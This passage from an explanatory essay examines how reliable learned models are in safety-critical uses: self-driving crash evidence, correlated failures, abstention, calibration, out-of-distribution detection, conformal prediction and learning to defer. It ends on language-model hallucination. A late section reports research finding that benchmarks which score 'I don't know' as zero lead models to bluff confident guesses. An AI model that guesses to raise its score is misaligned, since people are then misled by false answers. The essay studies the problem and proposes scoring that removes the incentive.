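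Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars must drive for developers to measure the death rate to within 20%. For a count of $x$ rare events, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the total, so a 20% margin requires $(1.96/0.2)^2$, or about 96 deaths. If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot drive enough test miles before release to show from death counts that the cars are safe.

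In 2015, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports more than 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. That is close to the required 275 million, but this requirement applies only if nobody died in a crash involving the cars. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. The total also combines many versions of the software, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that any change can introduce a new fault. Most importantly, much of this distance comes from commercial service, so it can't have been evidence for the decision to start that service.

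The evidence on less severe crashes is much better because they are more common. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The cars had 64 of these reportable crashes where human drivers would have had about 200, a gap far too large to be chance. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

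Companies report far more minor incidents than ordinary drivers do, so the IIHS researchers had to judge from each report whether a person would have called the police. They kept only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads, a figure that includes other companies' cars. Their results depend on those judgements but are consistent with other data. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covering 56.7 million miles, found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%). It found no statistically significant increase in any of its eleven crash types.

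Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers. Over 270 million miles, that is about 3 crashes instead of 57. These are the company's own figures, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also point out that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Even so, the evidence that these cars crash less than human drivers do on those roads is now strong.

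The cars have still failed in uncommon situations. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, and minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo concluded that its software had wrongly predicted how the towed truck would move, and it recalled the software on 444 cars. It issued later recalls because its cars had hit gates and chains and had passed stopped school buses. A low average crash rate can hide such faults, just as overall accuracy can hide failures on rare kinds of patients.

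Kalra and Paddock assume that nothing is known about how a car was developed. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence people already have. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, but see a 10% chance that it is ten times the human rate. Thirty million miles without a death would reduce that 10% to about 0.4%. If the worse possibility is instead twice the human rate, the same miles would reduce the 10% only to about 6%. A modest amount of driving can therefore rule out a terrible car, but not one that is somewhat worse than a human driver.

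### What does "recognise a pedestrian" require?

A conventional specification covers every permitted input. For example, it might require a tank to hold any pressure up to 10 bar. Nobody has written such a rule for recognising pedestrians in camera images. It would have to describe, in terms of pixels, people in wheelchairs, children in costumes and people half hidden behind vans. Developers use learned models largely because they can't write this rule. They collect labelled images instead, but the labels define the right answer only for those images.

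The lack of a complete specification also weakens the rest of the engineering argument. An inspector can check the line of code in a relief valve's software that compares the pressure with 10 bar. In a neural network, millions of parameters jointly produce each answer, and usually none of them corresponds to a requirement such as "detect wheelchair users". Testing every line of code doesn't solve this, because the code that runs a network is mostly repeated multiplications and additions. A test on a single photograph may run nearly all of it without showing whether the network will handle the next photograph correctly.

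Safety margins are also harder to define for learned models. A tank that holds at 20 bar will normally hold at 10, because lower pressure strains it less. Littlewood and Strigini explain that software usually lacks this continuity, because its failures come from specific combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. The same is true of an image model, which may recognise a pedestrian in heavy rain but miss one carrying a ladder in light rain.

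### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Training data also may not determine which model the developer gets. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. They retrained models with the same data and method, changing only random choices such as the parameters' starting values. The models did nearly equally well on ordinary held-out tests, but some differed much more on stress tests, which use deliberately altered or unusual cases.

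An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two blood tests, $A$ and $B$, have always given the same reading in a hospital's records, on a scale where 0 is normal. A model predicts the risk of deterioration as

$$f(A,B) = 0.10 + 0.05\,\big(wA + (1-w)B\big)$$

As long as $A = B$, every value of $w$ gives the same prediction for every patient, so neither the training data nor the held-out data can be used to choose $w$. The training method sets it by chance or by convention. Then the laboratory replaces its equipment, and test $B$ starts to read 2 units too high. The predictions don't change if $w = 1$, but every patient's predicted risk rises by ten percentage points if $w = 0$.

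A developer can look for this problem by training several models that differ only in their random starting values and comparing them on altered data. If the models disagree, something other than the evidence is determining their predictions. Agreement is less informative because they may all have settled on the same wrong value. The developer also has to think of the right alteration, which is the same difficulty as listing likely subgroups in advance.

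Conventional specifications also leave choices open, so two programs that meet the same requirements may differ in speed or memory use. But engineers try to write down every property that matters for safety, whereas a model's score on held-out data covers only the cases that happen to be in that data.

### Why a second model may not help

Redundancy works for the tank's pressure sensors if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate the benefit for three programs that vote on each action. If each fails once in a million runs and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, that is a failure rate of about $10^{-8}$ per hour. Without independence, the rate could be anything up to about $10^{-2}$ per hour.

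Software written by separate teams does not fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. The versions failed on about 0.07% of inputs on average, but they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still conclude, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that using several versions can be expected to give some increase in reliability over a single version.

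One reason for joint failures is that some inputs are harder than others. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. If two versions are developed separately, the probability that both fail on a random input is

$$E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if versions fail independently. The second is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Suppose each of two versions has a 10% chance of failing on any of the hardest 1% of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and if their failures were independent, both would fail on one in a million. They actually fail together on one in 10,000, a hundred times as often.

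Learned models can be much worse in this respect. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, warns that models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes because they rely on the same shortcuts. Its example is a train's obstacle detector that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently misses wheelchair users. If wheelchair users were missing from the training data, a second model trained on those data would probably miss them too. On such inputs $\theta$ is close to 1, and adding more models barely improves reliability.

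In the X-ray experiment described earlier, all eight models wrongly reported a collapsed lung in 42 of the 500 patients. If eight models were each wrong half the time, independently of one another, they would all be wrong together in only about two of 500 patients. The models in the experiment came from the same competition, so models with different data or sensors might make fewer errors in common. Checking a car's camera against radar is a more promising form of redundancy, because fog affects the two differently.

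Copies of one model can all fail in the same situation, as the two collisions with the towed pickup show. Identical copies of conventional software also fail together, but people vary more. If 1,000 drivers each have a separate one-in-1,000 chance of crashing on a given day, there will be about one crash a day. If 1,000 cars share a fault that makes them all crash in weather that comes once in 1,000 days, the average is the same, but all 1,000 crashes happen on one day. The average crash rate doesn't reflect this difference, which would matter to hospitals and emergency services.

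### Four safety strategies applied to learned models

Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, argue that minimising average loss is not enough where mistakes cause serious harm. One reason is that the average describes a very large number of cases, while a clinic may use a model on a few dozen patients. Another is that the data a model meets in use may differ from its training data in ways the developer doesn't know about. They therefore look for machine learning counterparts to four general strategies of safety engineering.

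| Strategy | Engineering example | Counterpart for learned models |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design: remove the hazard | An airship without hydrogen | Models that people can inspect, and features that cause the outcome |
| Safety reserves: leave room for error | A tank stronger than it needs to be | Training for the worst plausible conditions |
| Safe fail: stay safe when something breaks | An electrical fuse | Passing doubtful cases to a person |
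| Procedural safeguards: control how people use the system | Audits and posted warnings | Training for users, and open code and data |

Inherently safe design works for flaws like the asthma rule in the pneumonia models, which a doctor can find and remove. It helps less with recognising pedestrians, because nobody knows how to write an accurate image model that a person can check term by term.

The proposal for safety reserves improves on worst-group training, described earlier. Let $R(f,\theta)$ be the expected loss of model $f$ under conditions $\theta$ (here a set of conditions rather than a failure probability), and let $R^*(\theta)$ be the lowest loss that any available model could achieve under them. The developer chooses $f$ to minimise

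$$\max_\theta \big(R(f,\theta) - R^*(\theta)\big)$$

Subtracting $R^*$, the best achievable loss, prevents training from concentrating on a group whose outcomes are close to random. Suppose one group has a loss of 0.25 that could fall only to 0.24, and another has a loss of 0.10 that could fall to 0.02. Ordinary worst-group training focuses on the first group, while this rule focuses on the second because its loss can fall further. The developer still has to list the possible conditions and estimate the best achievable loss for each. An engineer's margin of 10 bar also covers some mistakes that nobody has listed, which this rule does not.

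Safe fail depends on whether a model can recognise the cases it should pass on and on how much time is available. A radiologist can look at a difficult X-ray again, but a car travelling at 60 miles per hour must respond safely within a fraction of a second.

The most reliable protection may lie outside the model. *Planning for Mistakes* describes driverless trains that run on fenced tracks, with platform doors that open only when a train is in the station and pressure sensors that stop the train's doors from trapping passengers. Engineers can specify and test each of these safeguards in the ordinary way, and they protect passengers even when the image model is wrong, though a city street is much harder to fence off than a train track. The design follows Johnson and Butler's advice in *Design for Validation* to make a critical system simple enough to analyse, with few interacting parts.

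Standards bodies have started to write rules for learned components. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance on machine learning in the same year, and the engineering bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been developing a joint aviation standard, ARP6983. EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and show that the data represent them. Some of the evidence for reliability must therefore come from the data rather than the code, which makes sense because a learned model's behaviour comes mainly from its data. But developers can check the data only against conditions that someone has identified.

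### Conventional systems fail too

A specification can omit something important. MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply. In 2018 and 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered it repeatedly on each of two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. The software broadly did what Boeing had designed it to do, but it relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds.

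Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mathematical proof of software applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, not to the real world. If the description leaves out a circumstance, even a perfect proof does not cover it. Conventional engineering therefore has unmeasured context too, and it is unfair to compare a real learned model with an ideal engineered system.

Conventional engineering has an advantage over learned models even after a failure. Investigators could trace the Boeing 737 MAX crashes to particular design decisions, and Boeing could change those decisions, for instance by making MCAS compare two sensors. Developers usually repair a learned model by adding examples and retraining it, which may change its answers to many other inputs, so they have to test all of those again.

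Whether a learned model needs to be as reliable as an aircraft also depends on what it replaces. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons are known to be so prone to failure that a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk. Similarly, Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that more than 90% of American crashes involve human error, and a self-driving car that crashes much less often than a person prevents injuries even if nobody can specify what it does. Replacing a relief valve with a learned model would be far harder to justify, because the valve already works and engineers understand how it fails.

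For driving, comparison with human drivers seems the right standard for deciding whether to allow driverless cars at all, provided that somebody keeps measuring how the cars compare. US companies must report driverless car crashes to the federal regulator, but IIHS notes that they don't have to report how many miles the cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates per mile.

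## Can a model tell which cases it should not decide?

A hospital can let a learned model decide some cases and pass the rest to a nurse. This is called abstention, and it is the main form of the "safe fail" strategy for such models. The difficulty is identifying, before anyone knows the outcome, which cases the model would get wrong.

### Weighing an error against a second look

The standard rule for abstention is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and passing a case on costs $c$. If the model's most likely answer has probability $p_{\max}$, deciding has an expected cost of $1 - p_{\max}$, so the model should abstain when

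$$1 - p_{\max} > c$$

For a yes/no question with $c = 0.2$, the model answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" if it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule doesn't need an exact probability, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same answer.

Suppose an emergency department assigns a penalty of 20 to sending home a patient who then deteriorates, 1 to admitting a patient unnecessarily, and 0.5 to having a nurse review the case (counting the nurse's own mistakes). For a patient whose risk of deteriorating is $p$, the expected penalty is $20p$ for sending them home and $1-p$ for admitting them. The model should therefore send home patients with a risk below 2.5%, admit those above 50%, and pass everyone else to the nurse. The penalty for a review can also vary between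 cases, as *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows. For example, it might be higher at night, when few nurses are on duty.

### Calibration

Chow's rule is optimal only if the model's probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. A more realistic aim is calibration. A model is calibrated if, among all cases to which it gives probability $p$, the outcome occurs in a share $p$:

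$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p$$

Overconfidence makes a model decide cases it should pass on. Suppose an error is ten times as bad as passing an X-ray on, and a model is 95% confident about each of 1,000 X-rays but right about only 800. Under Chow's rule, the model decides all of them, because a 5% chance of error is below the 10% threshold for passing a case on. Its 200 errors are twice as bad as passing on all 1,000 X-rays would have been.

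Developers can check calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes on held-out cases, and rescale the probabilities if the two don't match. They need to repeat the check after a distribution shift.

Calibration isn't enough either. If 10% of patients deteriorate, a model that predicts 10% for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but under the costs above it would pass every patient to the nurse.

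### Inputs unlike the training data

A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs will label a photograph of an aeroplane as one or the other, possibly with high confidence. Researchers have built many detectors for such unfamiliar inputs, which they call "out-of-distribution". Most rely on the trained network itself. Some flag inputs that the network classifies with low confidence, and others flag inputs whose internal representations are far from those of the training examples.

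In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that neither signal measures whether an input is unfamiliar. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had never needed to learn to tell dogs from cats, so its internal representations of them were similar.

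Low confidence can also mean that a familiar case is ambiguous. For example, a network may assign low confidence to each label when a photograph shows two familiar objects. To compare detectors, researchers often set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then count the unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based detectors let through more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average across 14 image models.

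Unfamiliar images are hardest to detect when they differ only subtly from familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests detectors on unfamiliar images taken from ImageNet's validation set rather than a separate collection. Across 21 detectors, the best combination of model and detector still missed 64.4% of the unfamiliar images. The model that did best on other datasets missed an average of 21.2% on those datasets but 65.0% on this one.

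Suppose a hospital's detector performed that well, and one patient in 100 was unfamiliar in this subtle way. Among 10,000 patients, it would flag about 35 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and miss the rest. It would also flag about 495 of the other 9,900, so only about one flag in 15 would be correct.

Results on other kinds of data vary widely. On tabular data like the emergency department's, the best of 17 detectors in *CCD* (2026) had an average AUC of 0.82 and let through about half of the unfamiliar cases. When the unfamiliar cases came from the second-smallest class in each table, its AUC fell to 0.69. In *MOOD* (2026), which covers 264 settings for predicting the properties of materials, every detector built without labelled examples of failure had a median AUC within 0.01 of chance.

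Detection can also work very well. On one set of brain scans in *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), the best detector had an average AUC of 0.99 on moderately different images, although another reached only 0.66. But a hospital can't assume that the best detector on someone else's benchmark will work on its own data. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 domains and found that the one with the best average result failed badly on ImageNet.

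The best detector on the brain scans also flagged every image from a different scanner. That is useful if the model can't interpret those images accurately, but if it can, the nurse has to review them needlessly. Li and colleagues note that developers often want a model to handle such changes instead of flagging them, and the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of outliers, it detected most kinds of unfamiliar image better, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

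### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers instead of a single one, and guarantees how often it will contain the truth. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a doctor wants to predict how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, with a range that is right 90% of the time:

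1. Set aside 999 past patients and fit a model to the others.
2. For each of the 999, calculate the size of the model's error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 900th. Suppose it is 6 mmHg.
4. For a new patient, take the model's prediction and add 6 mmHg on either side.

The new patient's error brings the total to 1,000. If this patient comes from the same source as the other 999, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900. If it is, the range contains the true value.

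The guarantee holds even for a poor model, although the range will be wider. It depends on the patients being exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so it no longer holds after a distribution shift.

For a yes/no outcome, the set can contain "deteriorates", "recovers" or both, and a hospital could have staff decide the cases where it contains both. However, the 90% applies to all patients together and may not hold for the cases left to the model. Suppose 500 of 1,000 patients get both answers and the rest get one. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the single answers, and the model would be right in only 80% of the cases it decides.

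The guarantee can also hide complete failure in a small group. If a group makes up 1% of patients and its ranges never contain the truth, overall coverage is still 90% as long as the ranges are right for 90.9% of the others:

$$0.99 \times 0.909 + 0.01 \times 0 \approx 0.90$$

Patients would prefer a 90% guarantee for people with exactly their own features. Barber and colleagues restate earlier proofs that, without assumptions about the distribution, any method with such a guarantee must produce ranges of infinite average width when features vary continuously, as blood values do. Past data almost never include anyone with exactly the same values, so they can't rule out completely different outcomes for people with those values. Assuming that risk changes smoothly would help, but the guarantee would then depend on that assumption.

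Barber and colleagues also proved that a weaker aim is nearly as hard to achieve. Suppose the doctor wants 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 1% of patients. A crude method is to raise overall coverage to 99.9%. If the ranges fail for only 0.1% of all patients, they can fail for at most a tenth of any such group. With 999 patients set aside, this means using the largest error instead of the 900th smallest. No method can do substantially better without further assumptions.

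If the hospital chooses the groups in advance, it can run the procedure separately for, say, men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and get 90% coverage in each group. Barber and colleagues extend this to overlapping groups by giving each patient the widest range from any group they belong to. This works well if the collection of groups is simple enough for the amount of data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later methods that come closer to individual coverage by relaxing the aim or adding assumptions.

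Small groups remain difficult. A group making up 1% of the 999 patients would have about ten people, and with ten errors the method has to base its range on the largest. With fewer than nine, it can't give a finite range. The groups also have to be defined by recorded features, so a subpopulation that nobody has identified gets no protection of its own.

### Learning when the expert does better

A model that abstains when it is unsure may pass a case to someone who is even less likely to get it right. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is worse at detecting them, the model should decide those cases despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed learning to defer, in which training minimises the loss of the model and the expert together:

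$$\sum_i \Big[(1-s_i)\,\ell\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big) + s_i\,\ell\big(y_i, m_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $m_i$ is the expert's answer, and $s_i$ is 1 if the model passes the case to the expert and 0 if it decides. If the expert had the same expected loss on every case, this would reduce to ordinary abstention with a fixed penalty.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when all errors cost the same, the best rule is to defer if

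$$\max_y P(Y = y \mid X) \;\le\; P(M = Y \mid X)$$

where $M$ is the expert's answer. A model that is 70% sure should decide if experts are right about 60% of such cases, and a model that is 90% sure should defer if they are right about 97%. Training the model and the deferral rule together can also help a simple model, because it doesn't have to fit cases that the expert will handle anyway.

In one of their experiments, the system classified small photographs into ten categories. They simulated a typical person using the recorded answers of online workers, and this simulated person was right 95.2% of the time. The network decided about half of the images, with 99.2% accuracy, and left the rest to the person. The combined system was right 96.3% of the time, only about one percentage point better than the person alone, but the person classified about half as many images. A simpler system,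 which estimated the confidence of the model and the person separately, reached 95.1%.

The method requires each training case to include the features, the true outcome and the expert's answer. Mozannar and Sontag had human answers for only 5,000 images, so they trained another model to predict which of 50,000 more the person would get wrong. A hospital would need nurses to record their judgement before seeing the model's, and would later need to learn those patients' outcomes. Those records become less useful as staff change, and they contain few rare cases.

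Madras and colleagues also simulated their experts. In a test on criminal defendants, they told the simulated judge whether each defendant had later reoffended violently, although the task was to predict any reoffending. This revealed part of the answer, which no real judge would know. The experiment still shows that a model can learn where an expert is unreliable. When they made the judge inconsistent for younger defendants, the model deferred less often for that group, and the best combination of the two was more accurate than either alone.

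Deferral can also increase unfairness. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 22.6 percentage points for the model alone and 3 points for a simulated expert. It rose to 44.9 points when the system gave each tweet to whichever had the higher estimated confidence.

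### Advice for people who follow it selectively

Often the expert makes every decision and the model only advises. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tests how to design advice for people who will ignore some of it. In an online game, 1,083 participants decided whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm knew only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants.

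One version of the algorithm recommended hiring an applicant if at least half of all applicants with the same personality type were good. A "complementary" version left engineers out of this calculation, assuming that participants would hire them whatever it recommended. Anyone who followed it blindly would have turned away some good engineers. Another version, called triage, gave no advice for two of the five personality types.

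| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| Best prediction for all applicants | 76.2% |
| Best prediction, withheld for some types | 78.8% |
| Complementary | 81.6% |

The most accurate prediction therefore isn't always the best advice for a person. But this was an unusually favourable test, because the designers knew exactly what the participants knew and showed them how applicants' quality depended on job and personality type. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a company's records of past unassisted decisions contain no information about when managers would follow advice. They propose training the algorithm on the cases people got wrong, assuming that people follow advice more readily in those cases. That assumption would need testing in each workplace, since the radiologists described earlier did worse with AI predictions when they were confident in their own reading.

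### When the decisive fact is missing

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same ordinary record, and 20 of them deteriorate. Ten of the 1,000 look grey, which nobody records, and eight of those ten deteriorate. A well-calibrated model gives all 1,000 a risk of 2%, below the 2.5% threshold for a review, so they all go home. A novelty detector would not flag such a common record, and a conformal set containing only "recovers" would be right for 98% of them. Learning to defer can't separate the grey patients from the rest either, because its deferral rule also uses only the recorded features and so must defer on all 1,000 patients or none.

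The model is applying Chow's rule correctly here. Sending everyone home has an expected cost of $20 \times 20 = 400$, while 1,000 full reviews would cost 500. If a nurse glanced at every patient and admitted only those who looked grey, the cost would fall to 242 (12 missed patients at 20 each, plus two unnecessary admissions). The glance would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 0.16 per patient.

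A missing fact that affects many patients is easier to deal with, because it makes their outcomes visibly uncertain. In the first section's example, an unrecorded fact divided patients into halves with risks of 4% and 28%. The model would estimate a 16% risk for all of them and pass them to the nurse, who might be able to tell the halves apart. Learning to defer can likewise reveal kinds of record on which experts do unusually well, even if the reason is missing from the data.

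Biased labels are harder to detect, because all these methods treat the recorded outcome as the truth. A model that predicts cost instead of illness can make confident predictions that are perfectly calibrated for cost. Learning to defer could make the problem worse, since a doctor who correctly recognised illness in a patient with low costs would be marked wrong.

| Method | Rare cases | Biased training data | Unmeasured context |
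|---|---|---|---|
| Chow's rule with calibrated confidence | If confidence is low for them | No | If the missing fact makes outcomes visibly uncertain |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | If their recorded features look unusual | No | No |
| Conformal prediction | If they belong to a named group with enough cases | No | On average, but not for the individual |
| Learning to defer | If there are enough expert decisions on similar cases | No, if the labels are wrong | For kinds of record where experts often know more |
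| Complementary advice | Not designed for this | No | If the designer knows what people know and when they follow advice |

When a patient's record looks ordinary, someone who can see the patient has to request a second look. The hospital therefore needs to let nurses start a review without waiting for the model to refer the case. It can also ask them to examine a random sample of the patients the model would send home, to estimate how often the record is missing a fact that would change the decision.

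## Do large general-purpose models escape these limits?

A large language model is a neural network trained initially to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Many newer versions, called multimodal models, also accept images. The hospital in the earlier examples could use such a model without training it on its own 60,000 visits, and could give it the nurses' notes along with the blood tests. The training text describes far more unusual patients than any one hospital treats, which is good reason to hope that these models handle rare cases and missing context better than a model fitted to one hospital's records. But some facts rarely appear in text, and text reflects the biases of the people who wrote it.

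### Facts that seldom appear in the text

Early language models answered factual questions much more reliably when the facts appeared often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a 2022 model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions that had about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

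People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but barely changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained anything that helped with the question.

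Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM models of different sizes that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters, over 5,000 times as many as BLOOM-176B, to do well on rare facts. BLOOM is now obsolete, and this forecast assumed that only size would change. The researchers found a more promising remedy in retrieval, where a program searches for a relevant document and gives it to the model along with the question. If the search finds the right document, the model depends much less on how often the fact appeared in training.

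### Why models invent birthdays

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Plausible but false answers like these are called hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training produces them even if every sentence in the training text is true.

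Their argument starts with a sorting task. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones drawn from the training distribution and half of them false ones chosen at random. A language model assigns every statement a probability, so it can sort the pile by calling a statement valid if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible false statements. Let $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ be the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly, and $\text{err}$ the share of false statements among the text it generates. Then

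$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of true statements that does.

The inequality holds because both kinds of sorting mistake lead to false output. The model fairly often generates the false statements that are above the threshold. A true statement below the threshold has too low a probability, and in a calibrated model, that missing probability must go to other statements below the threshold. Valid statements there can receive at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of it, so when there are far more false statements than valid ones, nearly all of it goes to false ones.

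Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small. If the model put too much or too little total probability above the threshold, scaling all of those probabilities down or up would reduce the training loss, so a flexible model will usually learn to do this.

The next step concerns facts that follow no pattern. Suppose each person's birthday is random and tells you nothing about anyone else's. If a birthday never appeared in training, the model can't work it out. To estimate how often this happens, let $\mu$ be the frequency with which a particular person's birthday comes up. The probability that the next question concerns a birthday absent from $N$ training examples is, on average,

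$$\sum \mu\,(1-\mu)^{N}$$

where the sum runs over people. The expected share of training examples whose birthday appears exactly once is $\sum \mu\,(1-\mu)^{N-1}$, which is almost the same number. The share of facts seen once is therefore a good estimate of how often questions will concern facts never seen at all, a result that goes back to Alan Turing.

With $\text{sr}$ for this share of singletons, Kalai and colleagues prove that for any training method, with probability at least 99%,

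$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for birthdays. If the training data contain 100 million statements of birthdays and 20% are singletons, the two middle terms come to about 0.02. At least 18% of what a calibrated model generates about birthdays will then be false.

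In Feldman's theorem, the errors come from failing to memorise singletons, but here the model may memorise every singleton and still make these errors, because they concern people whose birthdays were not in its training data.

The result depends on the assumption that the facts are arbitrary. An earlier paper on the same idea, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), contrasts such facts with those that anyone can derive from rules. *Innovation* (2026) describes a looser version of the assumption, in which some unseen statements are more likely to be true than others, but only by a limited factor. Many false answers involve facts that fit neither version. For example, DeepSeek-V3 also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but the later DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably because it spells the word out first. Reasoning of this kind cannot recover a birthday that was missing from the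 training text.

### Declining to answer

The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that replies "I don't know" to every question makes no false statements. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* also makes this point and adds that some questions are unanswerable for a model of any size. Abstaining increases $\delta$ only because calibration here means matching the training text. If that text rarely contains "I don't know", a model that says it whenever it should is miscalibrated in this sense, even if its stated confidence is accurate.

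Developers train language models further after their initial training, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work at OpenAI, argue that the usual tests discourage models from declining to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. A model selected for its scores on such tests will therefore tend to guess.

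They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model is right with probability $p$, answering earns

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

on average, which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$, for example, a mistake costs nine points. This is Chow's rule from the previous section, with a cost of $1-t$ for passing a case on. It would remove the reward for bluffing, which seems well worth doing, but the person who asked for the birthday would still need to find it somewhere else.

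### Rare diseases and unusual questions

A rare disease is not an arbitrary fact in this sense, because its symptoms partly follow from what it does to the body. A model might therefore recognise it from a few case reports combined with general medical knowledge. A model with retrieval could also find a report that was not in its training text.

A model may recognise the description of a rare disease and still not have enough information to diagnose it. Suppose a disease affects one person in 50,000, and a patient's symptoms are 200 times as likely with the disease as without it. The odds that the patient has it are only about 1 to 250, so a model is right to rank common explanations first, however many case reports it has learned from. If a blood test is positive 1,000 times as often in people with the disease as in people without it, whatever their symptoms, a positive result would raise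 the probability to about 80%. No model can supply that result, so the most useful thing it can do is suggest the test.

Children are common in clinics but underrepresented in medical research. Bahaj, Fadi and colleagues (2025) found in *PediatricsMQA* that language models and models that also take images did worse on questions about children, and they connect this with the broader imbalance in research. A larger model trained on the same literature would still have less material about children to learn from.

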